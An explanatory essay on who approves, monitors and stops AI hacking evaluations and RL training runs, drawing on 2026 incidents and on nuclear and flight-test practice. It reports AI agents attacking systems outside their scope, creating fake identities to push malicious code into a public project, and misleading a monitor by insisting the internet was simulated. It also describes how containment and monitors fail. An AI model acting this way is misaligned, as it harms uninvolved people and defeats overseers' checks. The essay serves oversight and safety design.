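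Anthropic hasn't said who approved these tests or who was responsible for checking the network settings. When one company writes the prompt and another builds the machines, each can easily assume the other has checked the connection. Nobody appears to have been watching the runs live, though each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then extended its search well beyond its cyber tests, to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other incidents as serious.

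In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' explanations. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Both accounts can be right, because closing the connection would have prevented the attacks, but a more careful model would also have stopped when it found the connection open.

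### How much a statement of scope helps

None of the four prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic suggested in July that a clearer prompt would probably have kept the model off the internet. Its later experiments gave mixed support for this.

Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue the attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

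These replays began after the model had gone out of bounds, so they may underestimate the effect of an instruction given at the start, which could keep the model from going out of bounds in the first place. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite having written instructions from the beginning. A statement of scope takes little effort to write and is worth including, but the containment has to work even if the model ignores it.

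### The British test with internet access left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of these used Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

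AISI built this sandbox as it intended, so checking it against its description would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the plan. AISI had considered the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It hasn't named the person who made the judgement or approved these runs. Approval for risky settings should therefore lapse when a more capable model arrives, so that someone has to decide again.

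AISI set up the test and was responsible for watching it, but had no monitoring designed for the purpose. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. Correcting the prompts would have been worthwhile but not enough, since agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed.

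### What Anthropic now asks of testers

Meta has disclosed a similar incident, so the problem extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. The practices that Anthropic requested from its outside testers in August apply whenever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandbox, agents or testing software:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
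- Before the first run, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings and then try to escape. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
- The tester confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- A monitor that knows those limits follows the model throughout the run. If the model breaks them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

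Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies but the statement becomes false. Discovering the error could give a model reason to doubt the rest of the exercise.

The escape test addresses a criticism by thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had left models unsupervised without first having them try their best to break out. At Irregular, even a brief attempt would probably have revealed the open connection. A well-built sandbox is harder to judge because, by the rule of three, 300 failed escape attempts are compatible with a success rate of 1%.

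Confirming that a task is solvable can also be difficult. The tester can repeat a known solution, but if nobody has solved the task before, the tester may be able to confirm only that the target is running and the model can reach it. The practices also don't require a working way for the model to give up, though one might have prevented the January incident.

The monitor also needs to be tested. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled it. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught all three of the incidents the company studied in depth, but staff had built these monitors after learning about those incidents.

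The list describes what testers should do but doesn't specify who at either company confirms that they did it, even though a misunderstanding between the two companies caused the original problem.

### Replies from the testers

Irregular has been running its own investigation. It published a blog post about its findings on 14 August and has promised a white paper after further evaluation, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

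AISI has announced changes similar to Anthropic's practices. It will require a reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default, watch evaluations as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Its sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the containment to the design of the evaluation. AISI's stated principle is that good containment shouldn't depend on whether the model tests the boundaries.

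METR (2026), which also runs evaluations, said in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside them. That is reassuring, but an initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did.

METR's independent investigation may be the best chance of learning who approved Anthropic's tests. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, which they can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees, according to Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. AISI plans to have METR review its own incident too.

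### A checklist for the 90,000 runs

For the invented cyber evaluation, the company and its outside tester could each complete a checklist like this one for their own servers.

| Check | How to do it | Who does it | Don't start if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Try outgoing connections from inside the sandbox, then have the model try to escape under supervision | An engineer who didn't build the sandbox | Any connection works that isn't on the approved list |
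| Tasks | Confirm that all 900 targets are running and reachable, and try the command for giving up | The people who wrote the tasks | A target is down, or the model can't quit |
| Scoring | Submit a correct answer obtained by a forbidden method | Someone who didn't write the scorer | The answer earns full marks |
| Scope | Compare the prompt with the real settings, and search online for every fictional name | A second reader | The prompt contains a false statement, or a made-up target shares its name with a real organisation |
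| Watching | Feed the monitor a transcript of a known escape, then stop a practice run | The person on call | The monitor misses the escape, or the run continues |

One person at the company should hold both completed lists and have the authority to delay the start. If the tester reports that its sandbox is closed, that person should ask for the connection test results, because Anthropic also had a description of a closed sandbox and it was not enough.

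Software can do much of the checking on 900 targets and repeat it each morning. Testing whether the sandbox can be escaped takes longer, but the team needs to repeat those tests only when the model or sandbox changes. A replacement task needs its own checks of the target, scoring and prompt, even when one reviewer can approve the swap.

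## Who signs, and on what evidence

The completed checklists for the hypothetical cyber evaluation will show whether the sandboxes are closed and the tasks work. Somebody still has to decide whether those results justify starting 90,000 hacking runs. The researchers who know the experiment best usually want it to go ahead, and people with no stake in it may need weeks to understand it.

### Five possible approvers

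The judgements in this table are rough, and a particular company could do better or worse than they suggest.

| Approver | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's manager | Knows the experiment in detail | Low, because the manager also answers for results and deadlines | Hours | Can stop the team's own work |
| A safety team | Good on hazards, less so on the experiment | Depends on whom its head reports to | Days | Often only advises |
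| A cross-company committee | Broad | Moderate, if every member is an employee | Days to weeks | At OpenAI it recommends, and leadership decides |
| The board | Little technical detail | Separate from the research team, but responsible for the whole business | Weeks | Full, if it hears about the experiment in time |
| An outside body | Depends on its access | High, if the company neither chooses nor pays it | Weeks to months | None over individual experiments under the main AI laws |

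A manager who has promised results by Friday shouldn't decide alone whether the sandbox needs another week of tests, even though managers can often tell quickly whether a change to the tools matters.

A safety team has less at stake in the result, but its head may not if that person also runs research. Chen relayed a report in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace OpenAI's head of safety (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). Such an executive could build safety into research from the start, but would also have to weigh each safety objection against delays to their own projects. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

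Committees and boards mostly deal with models that have crossed some threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes how bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council would approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic would take high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither arrangement would necessarily bring an ordinary test to anyone's attention.

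Proposals for an outside body have the same limitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July that an industry-funded standards body test frontier models up to 30 days before release. That body would receive a model after the company had done most of its experiments on it. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

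No approver is strong in every column, so there is a good case for requiring more than one signature. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on an earlier version of that policy, proposed that four groups should all have to approve a risky deployment or continued development past a checkpoint. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the 1986 launch but could not veto it. The presidential inquiry into the accident found that the engineers' managers also opposed the launch at first but changed their position after NASA challenged it, so a veto would have helped only if the person holding it had been prepared to use it.

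Extra signatures add delay and can also weaken the review, because each signer may assume that another has read the evidence closely. Giving each signer a different question to answer would reduce that risk.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases give approvers an argument to examine as well as a set of test results. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a defined activity is acceptably safe in a defined setting. For the cyber evaluation, its main parts might be:

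- **Claim:** During these runs, the model won't reach any computer except its targets and the servers on the approved list.
- **Argument:** All traffic out of the sandbox passes through one gateway, which connects only to the model. A model that took over every other machine in the sandbox would still have no other way out.
- **Evidence:** The engineer's connection tests, the results of supervised escape attempts and a copy of the gateway's settings.
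- **Assumptions:** The gateway has no flaw that the model can exploit, nobody will change its settings, and the model is no better at hacking than the version that tried to escape.

The argument for why the evidence supports the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Connection tests show that ordinary requests fail, but not what would happen if the model took control of the gateway. A reviewer is more likely to notice that gap when someone has written the argument down. Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for AI safety cases lacked this argument. It cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but did not explain why that evidence was enough.

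After approval, staff can also use the written assumptions to see which changes would undermine it. If an engineer alters the gateway, the team doesn't have to debate whether the change is important enough to report.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It defined development to include training and fine-tuning. OpenAI took up the same idea in 2026.

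### OpenAI's September guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 set out what a safety case for frontier RL should include. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains the technical points. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers approval and accountability. The table also uses thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

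| Subject | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | Have AI agents and people review the training data, study earlier runs, and adjust the scoring so that cheating loses reward |
| Measuring alignment | Test the model outside the run, track whether it notices that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block progress |
| Written reasoning | Keep automatic scorers from seeing the model's chain of thought |
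| Containment | Have training checkpoints attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, after a safety analysis |
| Monitoring | Watch runs live, alert an on-call person, pause the run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, and store transcripts where nobody can edit them |
| Dissent | Collect objections before the run, including through pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that it has gone wrong and explain why |
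| Approval | Have several senior leaders review the case, each with a veto |
| Accountability | Make the leaders responsible for the run answer for its safety case and for any incident response, including in their performance reviews |
| Pausing and undoing | Be able to pause or roll back the run, and trace where the model's output was used, for instance to generate data or score other models |
| Remaining risk | Give a complete account of the risks that remain |
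| Incidents | Escalate by severity, find the root cause, examine how staff detected the problem, and publish the findings |

In its containment advice, OpenAI acknowledges that testing a sandbox can itself be dangerous. Using a capable checkpoint to test the sandbox is an experiment, and OpenAI says it needs its own safety analysis first. Few published AI policies call so directly for a hazard review of an individual test.

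The approval rule, the strongest item, would let the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each refuse a run. But all three are senior leaders at the same company, and two of them lead research. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held by one level of management. If one executive does run both research and safety, the safety veto is also weaker than it appears.

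Linking leaders' performance reviews to how they respond to incidents could give them a reason to prepare, but it could tempt them to call an incident minor, so someone else should judge its severity. Thezvi also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard blocks it, which would make incidents harder to downplay.

Very little of this is firmly required while the framework is unfinished. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". IT之家 reports that OpenAI has begun putting the recommendations into practice, but that doesn't show that a run without a safety case would have to stop.

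The guidelines also cover only RL training. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, so a company could follow every item on the list in training and still start a similar evaluation without the three leaders' approval.

In a comment thezvi reproduces, Sean Heelan argues that OpenAI treats RL as something that must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks the company should instead have to guarantee, before starting a run, that it won't interfere with other businesses. An absolute guarantee is probably impossible, but he is right that the burden of proof should be on the company, so a run should wait if its approvers are still unsure whether the sandbox is closed.

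OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for any training run by the end of November 2026. It has agreed to show safety case documentation to one of its outside evaluators, which suggests it has prepared at least some of the material. Publishing a full safety case could reveal how to defeat the containment, but the company could still publish the claim, the main assumptions, the approvers' names and any dissent.

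### The November account of stage reviews

On 18 November, OpenAI described its controls at each stage of a model's development and deployment. During research, it relies on sandboxes. Before and during internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and against misaligned behaviour at scale.

A safety review is required before a model moves from one stage to the next, whereas most of the September guidelines are not requirements. It is less clear who decides. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, with oversight from a board committee, so someone else could presumably make some of them. A model can also stay in the research stage through months of training runs and hacking tests before it moves to internal deployment.

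OpenAI described a firmer rule for Astra in September, when Lehane wrote that the model had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL.

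The nearest public example of approval for a single training run is from August. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Conditional approval should work this way, with the evidence coming before the larger experiment. But this was OpenAI's biggest run, and the hold came shortly after a serious incident, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI treats ordinary runs.

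### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI developers should use safety cases, but think that the AI literature uses the term without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI safety cases starts only when a model is ready for release.

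Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect hazards at another. With OpenAI's research model, for example, training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings, and a reviewer who examined only the July test would not have known that. They also disagree that arguments about an organisation's culture and training are relevant only to weak models, because they think a more capable model probably needs a safer organisation around it.

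Staff may write a safety case to confirm a decision that someone has already made, which safety engineers call paper safety. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism fits AI safety cases better than the original engineering practice.

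The work they criticise contains partial answers. In one of the early papers, Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment but said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* included development in its definition. OpenAI's guidelines go further in answering the objection about timing, because they call for the argument before a run continues.

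A full lifecycle safety case would be far too much for an experiment that lasts an afternoon. A lab could keep one long case for the model and its research network, and add a page for each experiment. That page would be easy to write, but no more reliable than the long case it depends on.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI labs with the same access as employees.

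In September, Altman promised access of roughly that kind. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date.
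- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture problems such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. Most outside testers have had far less access. METR and Redwood had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot review published in October, which the company then said it had fixed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

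Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

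Access to Slack would matter for checking approvals, because staff may have raised doubts there that never reached the formal record. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. So currently nobody has the job of picking an experiment and asking to see its sign-off.

Under their agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that.

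Anthropic gives METR broader, employee-level access, as Abdullahi reported. Its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, raises a conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

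METR has shown that an outside reviewer can disagree with a lab in public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. The terms of a second review allowed METR to disclose any redactions. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), came out in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A review published after nearly four months can improve the next safety case, but it is too late for deciding whether to approve a test planned for the next day.

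### How a research reactor screens an experiment

Former OpenAI employee David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. He wants AI labs to have the layers of backup that nuclear plants and busy airports have, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Nuclear engineers also have a well-developed way of deciding who must approve an experiment.

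A research reactor, often at a university, exists partly to run new experiments. Its operator has a safety analysis report, which describes the reactor, the accidents it could have and the protection against them. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the operator may run an experiment that the report doesn't describe without asking the NRC first, but only under two conditions. The experiment must not require a change to the technical specifications, which are binding limits in the licence, and the operator must be able to answer "no" to eight questions. They ask whether the experiment would:

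1. more than minimally increase how often an accident already in the report might happen;
2. more than minimally increase the chance that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. do the same for the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a new result;
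7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the methods of calculation used in the safety analysis.

If any answer is "yes", the operator must get a licence amendment from the NRC before the experiment begins. Otherwise, the operator keeps a written explanation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The operator's safety committee checks this reasoning. Under ANSI/ANS-15.1, the industry standard on technical specifications for research reactors, the committee reviews each new experiment or class of experiments, and the facility's management then approves it in writing. At some reactors the committee itself must approve experiments. Substantive changes need another committee review, but a supervisor can approve minor ones. Because the committee can clear a class of experiments, staff don't need a meeting each time they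 irradiate another rock sample within the same limits.

This procedure combines several approvers from the earlier table. People who know the reactor handle familiar work quickly, and an outside regulator with the power to refuse decides on anything beyond the existing analysis.

An AI lab could adopt the question about new types of accident immediately. In May 2026, an OpenAI reviewer who knew about the notes on the shared server could have answered "yes" to it. But answering most of the eight questions requires comparing an experiment with an existing analysis, so a lab would first have to write down what its research network is supposed to contain, which accidents it has considered and what limits apply. It would also need somebody outside the lab to send the "yes" answers to, and no AI regulator currently has that job.

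### The electrical test at Chernobyl

A procedure like this depends on staff recognising that a test affects safety. On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The test had a safety purpose, but INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers, found that the test's planners had treated it as mainly electrical and that it had not received a proper safety review.

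The test also depended on the state of the reactor. The plan required a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. During preparations the power fell almost to zero, and operators could raise it to only about 200 megawatts, where this type of reactor was unstable. They ran the test anyway. When they pressed the shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the reaction in part of the core because of a flaw in their design, and the reactor exploded.

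The advisers' first report, in 1986, put most of the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to tell operators about its dangers. Safety reviewers who didn't know about the flaw in the rods might not have found it, but they could have asked what the operators should do if the reactor couldn't reach the planned power.

The AI incidents of 2026 were far less serious, but a lab could misclassify a test in the same way. If staff treat a hacking evaluation as a measurement exercise, they may send it to reviewers who know about scoring. A reviewer needs to consider what the test could disturb as well as what it is meant to measure.

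### A sign-off for the 90,000 runs

For the invented cyber evaluation, the committee's approval could fit on one page. The names and details are invented too.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Checkpoint 14 of the unreleased model. 900 tasks, 100 attempts each. Refusals and filters off. A command line, but no internet access and no contact between runs. 60,000 runs on the company's servers and 30,000 on the outside tester's. |
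| Claim and evidence | No run will reach a computer outside its approved list. Attached: the safety case, both completed checklists and the results of the 500-run pilot. |
| Assumptions | The runs share no storage. The gateway's settings match the attached copy. Checkpoint 14 is no better at hacking than the version that tried to escape. |
| Conditions | Run 500 more attempts, then stop for review. Each later stage may be no larger than the total number of clean runs so far, and needs the chair's written release. The attached stop rules apply throughout. |
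| Expiry | 30 days after signature, or immediately if anyone changes the model, its tools, the network or a shared server. |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, committee chair. The safety officer, Daniel Osei, and the outside member, Ruth Lindgren, each had a veto and did not use it. |
| Dissent | Ruth Lindgren thinks that two hours of supervised escape attempts are too few for such a persistent model. The chair has ordered another 24 hours of attempts before the first new stage. |

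The research lead is not listed among the approvers. The lead should sign the safety case to confirm that it describes the experiment accurately, and the committee should decide whether the experiment is safe enough. The outside tester's own reviewer would complete a similar page for the tester's 30,000 runs.

The assumption about hacking ability is the weakest, because the evaluation is supposed to measure that ability. The early stages can test the assumption. If the model solves far more tasks than the committee expected, the assumption has failed and the chair shouldn't release the next stage, even if no run has escaped.

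Lindgren disagreed without using her veto. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* allows this, since people would hesitate to raise smaller doubts if every objection stopped the work. Recording the objection and the chair's answer also makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of the problem.

An employee may be less willing than an outside member to put an objection in writing. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had left staff unsure what conduct was still acceptable. OpenAI answered that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

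Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But if employees believe objecting is risky, they will leave the dissent box empty whatever the company's policy. A committee could make writing down doubts part of the job by asking each member to name the assumption they trust least before anyone signs.

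## Stopping, changing and restarting a run

The committee's one-page approval covers checkpoint 14 for 30 days in a sandbox with particular settings. It should also specify which changes need a new decision, what ends the run, and what the team must show before restarting. Otherwise, it won't help if an engineer wants to replace the gateway on day nine or an alert arrives that nobody can explain.

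Test pilots have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also have to approach a limit without knowing exactly where it is.

### How flight testers approach a limit

Engineers can calculate the speed at which a new aircraft's wings will start to flutter, a vibration that can tear them off within seconds, but a pilot eventually has to fly fast enough to check the calculation. The pilot might fly at 300 knots, then 320, then 340, while engineers measure how quickly vibrations die away. If the vibrations die away more slowly than predicted, the team stops and finds out why, even though nothing has broken.

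Before the first flight, the team writes down each hazard and how to control it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts its own test flights into low, medium and high risk, and riskier flights need approval from more senior managers. Air Force test units also use safety review boards, which include experienced people from outside the project.

During a test flight, the crew works from test cards. Each card describes a manoeuvre, its limits and the conditions for abandoning it. If someone has a new idea in the air, the crew generally saves it for another flight. Anyone taking part, including an engineer watching the data on the ground, can call "knock it off". The crew then stops the manoeuvre, gets the aircraft into a safe condition and discusses the reason afterwards.

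One person can therefore stop a run, but restarting it takes several people. Under this rule, any of OpenAI's responders on 27 June could have stopped the run and debated the decision afterwards.

### SpaceShipTwo

Careful flight-test procedures can still miss a hazard that nobody wrote down. Scaled Composites built and tested SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane, for Virgin Galactic to fly paying passengers to the edge of space. Locks held the plane's tail down until the descent, when the pilots would raise it into a position called the feather to slow and steady the craft.

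On 31 October 2014, the copilot released the locks just after the craft passed 0.8 times the speed of sound, instead of waiting until 1.4 times as he was supposed to. According to the 2015 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the forces on the tail at that speed overpowered the machinery holding it down. The tail swung up without a command, and the craft broke apart. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

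Scaled's hazard analysis covered equipment failures that could raise the tail, but not a pilot unlocking it too early. The company assumed that trained pilots would operate the system correctly every time. The NTSB found that the copilot was recalling tasks from memory, under time pressure, with vibration and forces he hadn't recently experienced.

A stop rule may have added to that pressure. The crew had to abandon the flight if the locks were still closed at 1.8 times the speed of sound, because returning from space without the feather could be catastrophic. The rule was sensible, but it gave the copilot a deadline for opening the locks, when opening them too soon was fatal.

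The FAA requires a hazard analysis to cover human error. It gave Scaled an experimental permit in 2012 and renewed it in 2013 before its staff recognised that Scaled's analysis didn't meet this requirement. The agency then waived the requirement without being asked to by Scaled, and did so again when it renewed the permit in 2014. It relied on other protections, including pilot training and the gradual test programme. The NTSB found that the FAA hadn't made sure Scaled was following those protections or determined whether they would protect against a catastrophic human error.

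FAA staff were under pressure to decide within 120 days and were unclear about the line between protecting the public and protecting the flight. They found a gap in the analysis and let the flights continue without anyone filling it. The accident hurt nobody on the ground, so the FAA could argue that it had judged the public risk correctly. A committee would repeat the FAA's mistake if it recorded "operator error not assessed" as a remaining risk and signed anyway.

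The builders later added a device that keeps pilots from unlocking the feather too early. An AI lab can similarly use software that prevents a run from starting while an unapproved connection is open. Training engineers to check the setting is worthwhile too, but even a trained engineer will eventually make a mistake.

### When a change ends the approval

A stronger model, a new tool or an internet connection clearly makes an experiment different from the one the committee approved. A repair does too, but is easier to overlook. OpenAI fixed its shared server in July and restarted within days, on a repaired network that agents hadn't yet tried to defeat. A team that repairs a sandbox should test it like a new one.

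Changes to the monitoring count as well. If on-call staff who are tired of false alarms raise the level of suspicion needed to trigger an alert, the experiment loses some of its protection, even though the model and tasks stay the same. Running 5,000 agents at once when the approval assumed 500 also counts as a change, especially if the agents share equipment.

Training needs a different rule because every update changes the model. If any change ended the approval, an RL run would lose it almost immediately. The approval could instead limit how far the model may change. The team might test a saved copy every day and stop the run if that copy's hacking score rises above the score of the most recent copy that tried to escape the sandbox. The team should also stop the run if attempts to get around restrictions become more common, whatever the score.

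Some changes can't wait for the committee. If the gateway needs a security update on day nine, leaving it unpatched would be worse than changing it. An engineer can pause the runs, install the update and repeat the connection tests, and then one reviewer can approve the restart. A proposal to replace the gateway should go back to the committee.

A new gateway also affects the size of the next stage, which depends on the number of clean runs so far. Even 8,000 clean runs behind the old gateway would provide little evidence about the new one, so the count should return to zero and the next stage should be another small pilot. This discourages unnecessary changes, but it also gives researchers a reason to call a change trivial. An automatic record of every change would make that harder.

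### Stop rules for the 90,000 runs

The approval page for the invented evaluation referred to attached stop rules. They might look like this:

| What happens | What stops | What the team needs before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A run reaches a computer that isn't on the approved list | Every run, on the company's servers and the tester's | A known cause, a repair, new escape attempts and the committee's approval |
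| Runs exchange messages or files | Every run | The shared service removed, and the clean-run count reset |
| The monitor or the stop command fails | Every run | A repair, followed by successful tests with a known escape and a practice stop |
| The model solves far more tasks than the committee expected | The current stage | New escape attempts by this checkpoint, and the committee's approval |
| A target goes down | Runs on that task | A working target and one reviewer's approval |

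The committee would have to replace "far more" with a number before the run. Otherwise, people excited by a high score will decide what "far more" means after seeing the score.

The first rule stops everything because one escape can reveal a weakness that every run shares. Stopping only the run that escaped could leave thousands of others running behind the same faulty barrier. A broken target isn't evidence of a shared weakness, so the other tasks can continue.

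Frequent false alarms would make even a good stop rule hard to follow. If one run in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the full evaluation will have about nine, which would take four and a half hours to handle at 30 minutes each. At one per 100 runs, there would be about 900, which would take 450 hours if staff handled them one at a time. With that many, people would soon stop pausing the work, or stop looking closely before they restarted it. Reducing false alarms is therefore part of making the stop rule work, provided the team checks that the alarm still catches real escapes.

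### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

In August 2026, OpenAI published its own stop rule. If its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The August rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring staff to pause when they are unsure. If the alert on 19 July had met the rule's standard, staff would have had to pause the runs about five hours sooner than they did.

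The 30 minutes begin after somebody receives the alert. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds a concern, so an hour could pass before the activity stops. That is a long time if an agent is already attacking somebody else's computer. The rule is also weaker than an automatic cut-off because "expected to pause" leaves some discretion.

OpenAI responded faster to an incident in September. Its monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This is encouraging evidence for the monitoring, which OpenAI had already expanded by then, but one incident can't show how it performs at night or when many alerts arrive at once.

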